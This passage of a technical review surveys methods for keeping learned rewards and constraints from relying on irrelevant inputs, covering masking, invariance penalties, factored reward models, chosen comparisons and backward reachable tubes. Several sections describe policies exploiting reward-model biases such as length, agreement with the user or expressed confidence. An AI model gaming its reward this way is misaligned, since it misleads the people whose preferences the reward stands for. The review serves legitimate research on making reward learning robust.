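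Dai and colleagues want this extra information because demonstrations alone cannot show which inputs matter when those inputs always vary together. If a bowl always stands 20 cm to the left of the cup, "go to the cup" and "go 20 cm to the right of the bowl" produce identical actions until the bowl moves.

They also argue that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but their own formula does not support this. In the formula, when inputs are independent, each weight's variance depends on the number of samples but not on the number of inputs, so the total squared error grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

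In a user study, ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They recorded about 11 demonstrations without markers and speech and about 9 with them. For equal amounts of teaching time, policies succeeded in about 40% of tests when trained without markers and speech and over 77% when trained with them. Eight of the ten participants had used robots before, so beginners might find the marking harder. Dai and colleagues also warn that people may forget an essential object or name an irrelevant one.

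*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) needs nothing extra from the demonstrator. Its policy receives z = Ms in place of the state s, where M is the same matrix for every state and is learned along with the policy. The weights in each row of M sum to 1, so giving more weight to one input leaves less for the others. If one input is a noisy copy of another, using the copy adds noise to the predicted actions, so training should favour the original.

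In simulated tasks, the mask gradually suppressed the table and background while keeping the robot and the target object. Success still fell by at least 45% for every method when the table and lighting changed. Parekh and colleagues suggest that small remaining weights on image features caused much of TransMASK's drop in success. They note that irrelevant inputs can enter the mask by accident when the data set is small. The method would also fail if one input were an exact copy of another, because the imitation loss would be the same whichever one it used.

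These results do not apply directly to learned rewards, because a policy trained on a reward searches for high-scoring states, while one that copies an expert does not.

### Comparing the two approaches

The statistical ranking doesn't need names for the inputs, so it works even if nobody knows what a sensor reading means. People only have to provide demonstrations, but the method needs many of them to estimate probabilities. In Baimukashev and colleagues' tests, trained policies supplied the 100 to 200 trajectories with little effort, whereas a person would have to perform each one. Masked IRL used ten demonstrations per preference, each with a sentence. It also needs a state whose numbers have clear meanings and a language model that interprets them correctly.

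Naming the relevant inputs is easier than stating the rule. A driver who can't describe how the safe gap grows with speed can still say that speed and gap matter. But such lists are not always reliable, as Gaurav's two different lists for car-following showed.

Ranking candidate features can remove inputs that correlate weakly with the labels, but when there are many candidates, some unrelated ones will score well by chance. With 1,139 unrelated candidates and 150 trajectories, the largest correlation could average up to about 0.32, by the bound used earlier for chance differences. More trajectories reduce this figure, but they don't help separate the cup from the bowl that always stands beside it, because inputs that vary together perfectly receive the same score. An instruction that mentions only the cup can separate them without new data.

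A mask derived from an instruction selects the reward's inputs but does not control how the reward uses them. If the laptop is in the same place in every demonstration, the reward could penalize being near that place instead of being near the laptop. The mask for "Stay away from the laptop" permits this because it has to keep the gripper's position. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reports an error of this kind. When given only corrections to the robot's movements, none of the tested models learned that the feature concerned the laptop, and all gave high values near where the laptop and a cup had started. Demonstrations with the laptop in different places, such as the 20 object arrangements in Masked IRL's simulated data, make this error less likely.

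An instruction can also omit something the demonstrator responds to, such as a cable on the table that they steer around without thinking. The mask would then suppress a relevant input, while a ranking might place it near the top. A designer could therefore use both the mask and the ranking, and look closely at any input that ranks high but is missing from the instruction. Such an input may be a side effect of good behaviour or a part of the task that the demonstrator forgot to mention.

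## Keeping every input and penalising reliance on irrelevant ones

Ranking or masking inputs requires each one to have a separate meaning, such as a position or a speed. A camera image has no single number for the colour of a cube. A network can work out the length of a written answer from its words, so there is no length input to delete. In these cases the learned function has to receive everything, and the training objective or the training data has to reduce its reliance on irrelevant information. The instruction-based masking loss already kept every input, but it still required knowing which numbers to disturb.

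### A penalty on forbidding too much

The oldest remedy of this kind in constraint learning is a term that Anwar and colleagues added because they expected their network to overfit a limited set of demonstrations. Let ζ(τ) be the product of the outputs of their network ζ along a trajectory τ, where an output of 1 means allowed. Training maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations plus

R = −δ · Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|,

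where the sum covers both the expert's trajectories and the agent's. The weight δ was 0.5 for HalfCheetah and 0.6 for Ant. A fully allowed trajectory costs nothing and a forbidden one costs δ. Small doubts add up, because a value of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps gives a product of only 0.37.

The likelihood raises ζ on the expert's trajectories and lowers it on the agent's. Once the agent behaves like the expert, these two effects nearly cancel, but the penalty still raises ζ on both sets of trajectories. If the likelihood no longer supports a prohibition on recorded behaviour, the penalty therefore undoes it. The penalty has no direct effect on places that neither the expert nor the agent visits.

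The formula contains only the network's outputs, so it cannot favour one input over another. For example, a constraint on positions below −3 and a constraint on backward speed incur the same penalty, because both give the expert's forward runs a value near 1 and the nominal agent's backward runs a value near 0. The speed constraint forbids more states, including those a backward run passes through before it reaches −3. But a run's value is a product over its steps, so one forbidden step already brings it to zero, and further forbidden steps don't change the penalty. The penalty in effect counts forbidden runs, whereas one that counted forbidden steps would be slightly lower for the position constraint.

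Anwar and colleagues tested the effect of removing two other parts of their method, but not of removing this penalty. Their simpler baselines forbade too much when transferred to new robots, which is the error the penalty should reduce. But those baselines also used different training procedures, so the comparison does not show how much the penalty contributed.

### Rewards that suit every demonstrator

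To influence which inputs a function uses, training needs some sign that an input is irrelevant. Ovinnikov and colleagues look for this sign in the differences between demonstrators. They treat each demonstrator as a separate environment and assume that all of them pursue the same goal, so a good reward should explain every demonstrator's behaviour equally well. The method also applies to demonstrations recorded under different dynamics or from different starting positions.

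In the version for small environments, a neural network computes features φ of each trajectory, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. For each group of demonstrations e, the penalty is

D_e = ‖average of φ in group e − average of φ predicted by the current reward‖².

Training maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations while keeping the sum of these penalties small, with a strength λ that the designer chooses.

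In the grid, three groups of experts reach the same goal by different routes, with 400, 25 and 3 trajectories. Suppose one feature is 1 if the agent uses the popular route and 0 otherwise. If the reward predicts that route as often as it appears in the pooled data, 93% of the time, the three penalties add up to 0.07² + 0.93² + 0.93², or about 1.75, because the group of 3 counts as much as the group of 400. The lowest possible total for this feature is 0.67, when the reward predicts the route a third of the time. The network can remove the penalty entirely only by making the feature the same for all routes. A feature for reaching the goal equals 1 in every group, so it incurs no penalty as long as the reward predicts success.

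An alternative is to minimise the error for whichever group the reward explains worst. Ovinnikov and colleagues argue that this makes training concentrate on that group, whose habits may have as little to do with the goal as the majority's.

In the grid, the penalty produced a reward that reflected all three routes, and a larger λ improved it. A second grid had five groups of 50 trajectories that all moved from left to right. Ordinary training overfitted here too, so the failure does not require unequal group sizes. A penalty that favoured smooth rewards gave a simpler function but missed the increase towards the right shared by all five groups, which the invariance penalty recovered. Both results rest on visual comparison of the learned rewards.

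### Tests under changed dynamics

For larger tasks, Ovinnikov and colleagues use adversarial IRL, which gets its reward from a classifier that separates expert steps from the agent's steps. They multiply the classifier's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalise the squared slope of each group's error with respect to w. If the slope is zero for every group, making the same reward slightly stronger or weaker would not reduce any group's error.

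They tested this on five simulated robots, with ten expert trajectories for each. After learning a reward, they changed the robot's body mass, joint range or motor range, or the ground friction, and trained a policy from scratch. The table gives the true reward after a change in body mass, averaged over ten runs, for an adversarial method called AIRL.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty | Expert |
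|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 | 3,168 |
| Walker2d | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 | 3,120 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 | 4,774 |

With two other adversarial methods included, the invariance penalty beat ordinary training in all 15 comparisons and beat the smoothness penalty in 14. But smoothness alone accounts for most of the gain on three of the robots, so much of the original failure may have been general overfitting. Ovinnikov and colleagues also gave the invariance penalty an advantage in tuning, because they tried four non-zero strengths for it and only two for smoothness, then reported the best for each robot. Someone without access to the true reward could not choose the strength this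 way, and the researchers name the lack of an automatic procedure for choosing it as the method's main limitation.

The researchers made the demonstrators in these tests differ by adding random noise to a trained policy's actions with probability 0.3 at each step. This is a weaker test of the idea than using experts with different habits. The penalty made no significant difference during the original training. It helped only when policies were retrained under new dynamics, so a designer who tested only the original task would have had no reason to use it.

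### When all demonstrators share a correlation

If all three groups in the grid had used the same route, its feature would average 1 in every group. A reward that predicted this route would incur no penalty, so the network would be free to rely on it. On the running robot, every expert who respects the limit while maximising distance runs forwards, so forward speed looks as invariant as position. Adding a single group of permitted backward runs would remove that apparent invariance, provided the designer kept those runs separate from the other groups.

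The second environment does not always need labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested this with a puzzle that asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five foods. In the training puzzles, four items came from one category, such as fruit, so the rule "choose whatever is not fruit" always worked. A reward model trained only on those puzzles often did no better than chance (20%) on other categories. A model that also received unlabelled puzzles from the new category learned the correct rule. This method still requires data in which the irrelevant pattern changes.

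### Splitting a language model's representation

Reward models for language models usually train on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and they can learn to reward the length, tone or formatting of the responses people prefer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant length biases in every reward model it tested. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (January 2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues introduced CausalRM, a method intended to remove such dependences without naming them in advance.

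A standard reward model takes the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, a long list of numbers h, and computes a weighted sum. CausalRM first converts h into two shorter lists. One, z_c, has 128 numbers and should contain what matters for the reward. The other, z_n, has 512 and should contain everything else. Training enforces the split in four ways:

1. The reward is a weighted sum of z_c alone, fitted to the human comparisons.
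2. A second predictor tries to identify the preferred response from z_n. Training improves this predictor but adjusts z_n in the opposite direction, so that z_n becomes useless for the prediction.
3. A decoder has to reconstruct h from both lists together, which discourages the network from simply discarding information.
4. A penalty limits the information in each list by keeping its distribution close to that of random noise.

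None of these steps distinguishes length from quality when both predict the label. Suppose longer responses win 70% of comparisons. Length then helps to identify the preferred response, so step 1 encourages keeping it in z_c and step 2 removes it from z_n. Only the limit in step 4 discourages keeping length in z_c, and length may predict the label well enough to stay there anyway.

The paper proves that the relevant part can be recovered, up to a reversible change of coordinates, under certain conditions. Two of these are that the learned list has the same distribution in every environment and that the environments differ enough in the irrelevant part. The second condition excludes correlations that hold in every environment, as with the demonstrators who all run forwards. But the training objective does not enforce the first condition, because it does not compare environments.

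The results are better than this analysis suggests. The next table compares CausalRM with a standard reward model and InfoRM, an earlier method that has a single list with limited information. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Standard | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of maths solutions, same source as training | 67.9 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Comparisons of maths solutions, other sources | 83.0 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
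| Comparisons of dialogue responses, same source | 70.6 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Comparisons of dialogue responses, other sources | 59.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Correct maths answers after policy training, same source | 67.8 | 48.0 | 74.0 |
| Correct maths answers after policy training, other sources | 83.1 | 49.9 | 89.6 |

The gains in accuracy were modest, and on MATH, a benchmark of harder problems, the standard model was better (60.2 against 58.4). The effect on the trained policies was larger. InfoRM's policy collapsed because it often stopped giving its final answer in the required format. In dialogue, a language model acting as judge rated CausalRM's policy better than the standard one in 54.8% of cases and worse in 12.1%, with ties in the rest.

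### Planted phrases and edited answers

Yang and colleagues also planted a spurious correlation in the dialogue training data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 94% of the time. In the test data, 30% of preferred responses and 30% of rejected ones had the phrase, so it no longer indicated which was better.

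If the phrase was added independently to each response, 42% of test pairs had it in exactly one response. A model that always chose that response, and matched the standard model's usual accuracy on the other pairs, would score 61.9%. The standard model scored 59.2%, close to what complete reliance on the phrase would produce. CausalRM scored 70.6%, 1.7 points below its result without the planted phrase. Two methods that were given the phrase to ignore scored lower, at 66.7% and 67.1%.

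Removing the second predictor lowered the score to 67.3%, and removing both limits on information lowered it to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing. The limits therefore seem to contribute more to the score than the second predictor does, as expected from the analysis of the four steps, although removing them also reduced accuracy on ordinary maths comparisons.

To test whether rewards depended on length, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred maths solutions by length and compared the average reward of each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, against 0.12 and 0.09 for the two methods designed to control length. A reward that ignored the solution altogether would also vary little, so they ran a second test in which they edited only the final answers. When a correct answer was made wrong, CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the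 standard model. The figures were similar when a wrong answer was corrected.

The extra parts are cheap. Training the maths reward model took 6.5 hours, against 6.2 for the standard one.

### Using the prompt to identify relevant content

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) supply a signal that CausalRM lacks. They assume that a good response contains information about what the prompt asked, while padding or flattery would fit any prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's representation from a response, using four different responses to each of 20,000 prompts. The four responses are more likely to share information about the prompt than features of any one writer's style. The reconstruction error s is low when a response stays on the subject.

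The reward model then trains on

loss = −log σ((r_preferred − r_rejected) + k(s_preferred − s_rejected)),

where σ converts a difference into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and k sets the strength of the signal. During training, off-topic responses get a bonus of k·s on top of the learned reward r. To predict the same preferences, r has to compensate by scoring those responses lower. After training the bonus disappears and the lower score remains.

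The decoder favoured an original response over a stylistic rewrite of it in 87.7% of cases. Its accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses was near 50%, about chance, so it adds a separate signal and cannot replace the human judgements. Adding this signal raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 83.22% to 86.83%.

The assumption fails when the best response is a refusal. A refusal of a dangerous request contains less information about the prompt than a harmful answer does, so Lu and colleagues switch the signal off when the preferred response looks much less relevant than the rejected one. The method could also fail to filter out style that goes with particular kinds of prompt. Code formatting, for instance, would help the decoder recognise a programming question whether or not the code worked.

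### Correcting named biases

Other methods start from a list of known biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures five features of style, including the number of characters and paragraphs, and corrects for them when the trained model scores a response. This avoids retraining but leaves any bias not on the list uncorrected.

Correcting a bias can also create the opposite one. *One Bias After Another* found that some models trained on data curated to discourage long-windedness preferred short, wrong answers to correct ones. The paper's method finds a direction in the model's representation that separates long correct answers from short ones, and reduces the reward's dependence on that direction. In a controlled test, this significantly weakened the bias towards short answers without lowering accuracy.

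*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated irrelevant features at once, so a policy that can no longer gain from length will exploit another feature, most likely agreement with the user or expressed confidence. Measuring only length after correcting for it would therefore show an improvement even if the policy had become more flattering.

### Choosing comparisons that separate the inputs

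All these objectives work with whatever correlations the data contain. Better comparisons can weaken the correlations themselves. Chen and colleagues took this approach in their grid worlds, where a reward can depend on still water in a glass instead of on reaching the goal. They limited low-reward runs to at most 10% of the recordings, because in practice failures are expensive to collect. Their method, IMPEC, decides which of the recorded runs a person should judge:

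1. Train a reward network that has a probability distribution over its weights, and draw ten versions of it.
2. Find the recorded run on whose rank the versions disagree most.
3. Ask the person to compare it with runs already ranked, until its place is clear. Runs of equal quality share a place.
4. Add every comparison that follows from the new ranking to the training data, and repeat.

Suppose half the versions reward the goal and half reward still water. Both halves agree about a run that goes straight to the goal and stops, so judging that run provides little information. If one half is certain that a run that stops halfway ranks high and the other is certain that it ranks low, judging it provides one bit of information, enough to rule out half the versions. But the recordings must already include such a run, since IMPEC does not collect new ones.

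Ranking also produces many comparisons from few judgements. Ranking 30 runs by repeatedly halving the list takes at most 119 judgements and yields 435 ordered pairs. The additional pairs give these runs more weight in training but contain no new information, because any function that orders neighbouring runs correctly also orders every other pair correctly.

Each method could use 300 judgements, or 600 in the moving-goal and door tasks. The table gives the average true return over five training runs and the p-value for IMPEC's improvement.

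| Task | Irrelevant input | Ordinary training | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | Still water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | Still water | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava, moving goal | Usual position of the goal | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetching a key | Yellow | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
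| Going to a door | Upper wall | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

IMPEC mainly prevents complete failures. In a larger test, 2 of 25 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 of 25 with ordinary training. Chen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.08 for this difference, while an exact test gives 0.12, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Choosing single pairs by how informative they were, without building a ranking, also failed in 6 of 25 runs. Ordinary training needed ten times as many comparisons as IMPEC's initial 150 pairs before its results varied as little between runs as IMPEC's did.

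The judgements in these experiments contained little noise. An error in placing a run would affect every comparison derived from its position, and Chen and colleagues list sensitivity to noise as a limitation.

### Ties, edited answers and reasons

Comparisons without a winner can be even more direct. Suppose two responses are equally good but differ by an amount d in an irrelevant input with weight w. If training counts the tie as half a vote for each, its loss is

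−½ log σ(wd) − ½ log σ(−wd) ≈ log 2 + (wd)²/8.

This penalises only the squared weight of the irrelevant input, whereas an ordinary weight penalty also shrinks the weights of the relevant ones. According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya and colleagues showed earlier in 2026 that training on ties reduces spurious dependence overall. *Selective Tie Learning* builds on this by selecting the ties with the greatest estimated influence on that dependence when the training budget is limited. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses a related method, reweighting existing comparisons according to how strongly each affects the model's behaviour.

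A designer can also create the missing comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a reward model on answers altered in one relevant attribute at a time. Its theory assumes that no irrelevant attribute is an effect of a relevant one. Length often violates this assumption, because making an answer more complete usually makes it longer.

Finally, the judge can explain a choice. Hwang and colleagues use such reasons to guide how the reward function represents a trajectory. In their cube tasks, the reason "because it is larger" would show that the choice was based on size rather than colour. They report significantly less reliance on irrelevant features than with existing methods. Like a mask, this method depends on the person naming the right property.

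### Comparison with feature selection

| Approach | What it assumes | Extra cost | Possible check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | Separate inputs, and a way to pick the right ones | From one ranking to repeated constraint learning | Read the list of inputs |
| Forbidding as little as possible | Simple constraints are more likely | Almost none | Look for blocked but permitted behaviour in a new task |
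| Invariance training | Demonstrators share a goal and differ in irrelevant inputs | Records of who did what, and tuning | Retrain under changed dynamics |
| Factored representation | Relevant and irrelevant parts are separable | About 5% more training time for CausalRM | Edit one attribute at a time |
| Chosen comparisons | The recordings contain runs that separate the inputs | Extra training during data collection | Score new runs that break the correlation |

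Feature selection is the only one of these approaches that rules out direct dependence on an input. If the constraint function does not receive forward speed, changing the speed while every remaining input stays fixed cannot change the cost. No experiment is needed to confirm this, although the function may still use another input that varies with speed. The other approaches only reduce the dependence, so researchers have to measure how much remains.

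Measuring reliance on each input is simple for a robot whose state has 18 numbers, because a designer can disturb each number in turn. A written response has no complete list of attributes to disturb. Yang and colleagues' tests cover length, one phrase and the final answer, so a policy could still exploit an untested feature of style.

Mistakes also do more harm in feature selection than with a penalty, as the masking experiments showed. Where the inputs have clear meanings and the designer is confident that some are irrelevant, the designer could remove those and penalise reliance on the doubtful ones.

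## When removing an input does harm

Feature selection can also remove an input that the true reward or rule depends on. The learned function must then be fitted to the same judgements or behaviour using only the remaining inputs, and it often gives them weight they should not have. Removing a relevant input can therefore make the function depend on irrelevant ones, which selection is meant to prevent.

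### Feeding without information about the food

Tien and colleagues tested this in their simulated feeding task. They trained one reward function with inputs describing the food, such as how many pieces had reached the mouth, and one without those inputs. The preference labels depended on the food in both cases.

| Reward used to train the policy | True reward earned | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned with the food inputs | 126.1 | 0.973 |
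| Learned without the food inputs | −120.8 | 0.040 |
| True reward, with a policy that cannot observe the food | 128.9 | 0.990 |

The policy in the last row succeeded without observing the food because the simulator calculated its reward from the food. By trial and error, the policy could find spoon movements that produced high reward and repeat them. A learned reward function has no such signal to learn from, so it may need an input that the policy can do without.

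The 0.973 is well above the 0.603 for the same task in the main experiment, so something else in the set-up probably differed. The result without the food inputs is far below both.

That policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The reward network had put more weight on one joint angle, two components of the motor command and one component of the vector between spoon and mouth. Tien and colleagues consider only the last relevant. Their true reward does penalise large motor commands, but that would not justify a steady preference for commands in one direction.

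A small regression shows where such weights come from. Let the true reward equal u, the state of the food, and let z be a joint angle that does not affect it. Both have variance 1, and their correlation in the recordings is ρ. A linear fit with both inputs gives u a weight of 1 and z a weight of 0. Without u, the best weight for z is

Cov(u, z) / Var(z) = ρ.

With ρ = 0.6, an irrelevant joint angle gets a weight of 0.6, and adding more recordings of the same kind only makes that estimate more precise. A policy can then raise its score by turning the joint, whatever happens to the food. In the experiment, removing the food inputs raised the divergence between the recordings and the policy's behaviour from 4.7 to 45.7, while noisy labels raised it only to 13.2.

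This error was easier to detect than the errors that irrelevant inputs cause. An EPIC distance of d between two rewards corresponds to a correlation of 1 − 2d² after shaping is removed. On the recordings, the learned reward's distance from the true reward was 0.165 with the food inputs and 0.684 without them, which gives correlations of 0.95 and 0.06. Calculating EPIC requires the true reward, but a function that fits the recordings this badly would probably also do poorly on held-out comparisons.

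### Relevance depends on the other inputs

Even someone who knows the true reward can misjudge which inputs it needs. Tien and colleagues list 21 of the feeding task's inputs as irrelevant, including the spoon's position. But their formula for the true reward uses the spoon's present and previous positions, presumably to judge how it moves. Without the 21 inputs, the reward function still receives the previous position and the vector between spoon and mouth, but it no longer receives the head's position, so it cannot compute where the spoon is now or how far it has moved. This may be one reason removing the 21 inputs did not help in this task.

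In the scratching task, the formula uses the target's position, which is also on the list of irrelevant inputs. Removing it does no harm, because the remaining inputs include the tool's position and the vector between tool and target, and subtracting one from the other gives the target's position. Whether an input is relevant therefore depends on which other inputs remain.

The scratching task also shows that having all the relevant information may not be enough. The learned reward failed until Tien and colleagues added a yes-or-no "scratched" input, which reduced the divergence between recordings and behaviour from 15.6 to 8.6.

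A simplified example shows why one input can matter so much. Suppose a scratch occurs when three conditions are all true: contact near the target, movement and limited force. If each condition is independently true half the time, the best linear fit to "scratched" gives each a weight of 0.25, with a constant of −0.25. Waving the tool gently through the air meets two conditions and scores 0.25, although it is not a scratch. A neural network can represent the correct combination, but the nearly constant gradients that Tien and colleagues observed suggest that their network had learned something close to this sum.

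A selection method that only chooses among existing inputs could not have solved this problem. Someone had to know what a scratch was and write code to detect it.

### When a crash can no longer be avoided

It is also harder to decide which inputs are relevant to a constraint, because an input can affect whether a violation is avoidable without affecting whether one has already occurred. For example, a car's speed doesn't affect whether it has hit a wall, but it does affect whether the car can still stop in time. If the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s², its stopping distance is v²/(2 × 5), which is 10 m from a speed of 10 m/s and 40 m from 20 m/s.

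A limit on position alone cannot separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. If the limit is 10 m from the wall, a car that reaches it at 20 m/s and brakes fully still hits the wall at about 17 m/s. If the limit is 40 m from the wall, a car travelling at 10 m/s loses 30 m of road it could safely use.

Qadri and colleagues proved that constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, instead of the rule itself. Demonstrations cannot distinguish the two because every run that enters the tube ends in a crash, so a policy that never hits the wall never enters it. The proof relies on a bonus for randomness, which gives the agent some chance of visiting every state, and on an expert who visits every state outside the tube. The latter is a demanding requirement, but Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations of several tasks make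 it easier to meet because together they cover more of the safe states.

The proof assumes that the constraint function receives the whole state. If position were the only input, the classifier would compare how often the agent and the expert visit each position, regardless of speed. An expert who sometimes approaches the wall slowly visits every position in front of it, so removing speed would recover the actual rule, which forbids only the wall itself. If all the experts turned away at high speed, however, their data would not include the positions near the wall, and the learned constraint would forbid those positions too.

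How far the tube extends beyond an obstacle depends on the car's agility. Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that moved forwards at 0.6 units per second by default, with a disturbance that could push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could change its forward speed by 1.5 and the other by only 0.7. When facing the obstacle, the agile car could therefore reverse at 0.9, just enough to withstand the strongest diagonal push of 0.85. The other car could reverse at only 0.1, so the disturbance could force it into the obstacle from some distance away.

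Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining differences between the learned constraints and the calculated tubes to gaps in the demonstrations. They add that earlier studies gave the impression that constraint learning always recovers the rule because they often used agile systems, where the tube is almost the same as the failure set.

### Whether the constraint has to warn in advance

How important speed is as an input for the car depends on how the constraint is used. An agent that trains on the total cost of whole runs can learn to brake early from a constraint on position alone, because braking late incurs a cost at the wall. A safety filter that approves or corrects one action at a time needs a warning before the crash becomes unavoidable.

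*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* trains such filters from learned constraints. In one task, a simulated drone has to avoid the ground. Its state has six numbers, and only the height determines whether it has crashed. But every run starts at nearly the same height, about 2 units up, with the drone tilted by roughly 72 degrees. Height alone is a poor measure of the danger at the start, which also depends on how the drone is tilted and moving.

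Including the right inputs did not guarantee an accurate constraint. The constraint function received all six numbers, yet filters trained with its labels let the drone crash in 17.1% of runs, compared with 1.5% for those trained with correct labels. A simpler robot in the same study could stop instantly, so its tube (the states from which it could not avoid a collision) was just the obstacle, and it never collided when using the learned filter.

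A filter can safely leave out speed if the robot stops between actions. *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (2018) states this assumption for robot arms that move from one position to the next and come to rest at every step. A designer who used the same inputs for a car would also be assuming that the car stops between actions.

### Transfer to a vehicle with different brakes

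The tube also depends on the brakes:

| Maximum braking | Stopping distance from 10 m/s | Stopping distance from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | 20 m | 80 m |
| 5 m/s² | 10 m | 40 m |
| 10 m/s² | 5 m | 20 m |

A constraint learned from the middle car would forbid the car with the strongest brakes from being 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, although that car could stop in 20 m. It would also permit the car with the weakest brakes to be 40 m away at that speed, although that car would hit the wall at about 14 m/s even with full braking.

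Qadri and colleagues reason that a constraint learned from a very agile system suits a less agile one, because that constraint is close to the rule itself. The less agile agent still has to train on whole runs so that it learns to act early enough. A constraint from a less agile system is too strict for a more agile one. They add that a constraint from a moderately agile system would also make a sluggish one too cautious, but this does not follow if, as they assume, the sluggish system's tube contains the moderately agile system's tube. From any state outside its own tube, the sluggish system can stay outside that tube indefinitely, and therefore outside the smaller tube as well. For example, a car with the weakest brakes that starts braking 80 m from the wall never enters the states forbidden to the middle car, so the transferred constraint does not make it more cautious.

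Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on the dynamics. For the cars, another solution would be to supply the margin,

m = distance to the wall − v²/(2b),

where b is the braking limit of the car in question. The condition m ≥ 0 then means the same for every car. Like the "scratched" input, the margin combines several measurements in a way that a person has to work out beforehand.

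Successful transfers between simulated robots, such as those by Anwar and colleagues, are a weak test of this problem. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated their transfer experiments with another method and ten random seeds. The constraints learned by this method worked slightly better on the new robots than those of one earlier method and far better than those of two others. But if these robots can stop within a short distance, ignoring their speed does little harm. A loaded truck would be a harder test because it needs more distance to stop.

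### Recognising that an input is missing

When the dynamics are known, a learner can look for the rule itself. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator minimises a known cost, such as path length. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample trajectories that the system could physically follow between the same start and goal, at a lower cost than the demonstration.
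2. Treat each of them as breaking the unknown rule somewhere, since the demonstrator would otherwise have preferred it.
3. Divide the space of the chosen inputs into cells. Find a labelling that forbids no cell on a demonstration and at least one cell on every cheaper trajectory.

A grid of 25 cells has about 34 million possible sets of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256, and trajectories with lower cost than the demonstrations reduced them to 3. No further demonstration could have distinguished those three, because no lower-cost trajectory passed through only one of the two uncertain cells.

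In another test, a robot crossing hilly terrain had to avoid slopes steeper than 0.05. The method recovered this limit exactly from a single demonstration when slope was its only input. Given position instead, it could at best have learned which places to avoid on that terrain.

The third step can also help detect a missing input. If a trajectory scores better on the task objective than the demonstrated one but passes only through cells that the demonstrations have shown to be safe, no labelling can satisfy both requirements. Either the demonstrator did not choose the best-scoring permitted route, or the rule depends on something missing from the inputs.

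A task from Anwar and colleagues shows how this could happen. An agent is supposed to drive clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points each time it enters certain tiles. Without a constraint, it cheats by stepping back and forth at one of these tiles. The expert drives around the whole track, so a constraint based only on position must allow every tile that the cheating agent uses. Anwar and colleagues' constraint function also received the action, so it could forbid driving the wrong way.

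If the constraint function lacks an input it needs, the agent in the usual constraint-learning loop would keep earning more reward than the expert, because the function cannot raise the agent's cost without raising the expert's. An irrelevant input produces no such sign on the original task. But a missing input can also go unnoticed if another input can substitute for it, as forward speed can for position on the running robot.

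### Weighing the two errors

Keeping an irrelevant input or removing a relevant one can ruin a policy, as Tien and colleagues found with a spinning arm and a feeding robot. The two tasks differ, so the results do not show which error is generally worse.

A linear regression gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose there are n independent examples with noise of variance σ², and every input has variance 1. Keeping an irrelevant input that is independent of the others adds about σ²/n to the expected squared error. If a policy later makes that input vary k times as widely, the addition grows to k²σ²/n. Leaving out a relevant input with weight a adds a²(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variance that the other inputs can predict. This second error does not shrink with more data. The two are equal when

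n = k²σ² / (a²(1 − R²)).

With σ = 1, a = 0.5 and R² = 0, the break-even point is 4 examples if the policy stays within the recorded range. It rises to 2,500 if the policy makes the irrelevant input vary 25 times as widely, as with the arm that sped up from 2 to 50. So keeping a doubtful input is usually better if the function will only score behaviour like the recordings, but much riskier if a policy will optimise the function.

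The calculation covers only dependences that arise by chance. A side effect such as forward speed can keep its weight no matter how many examples there are. The formula also underestimates the harm from a missing input if the policy breaks the link between that input and the inputs that helped predict it.

Gaurav's greedy loop tended to keep inputs, retaining every relevant one along with several irrelevant ones. This tendency is sensible if a later step can reduce reliance on the extra inputs, because no later step can use an input that the function never receives.

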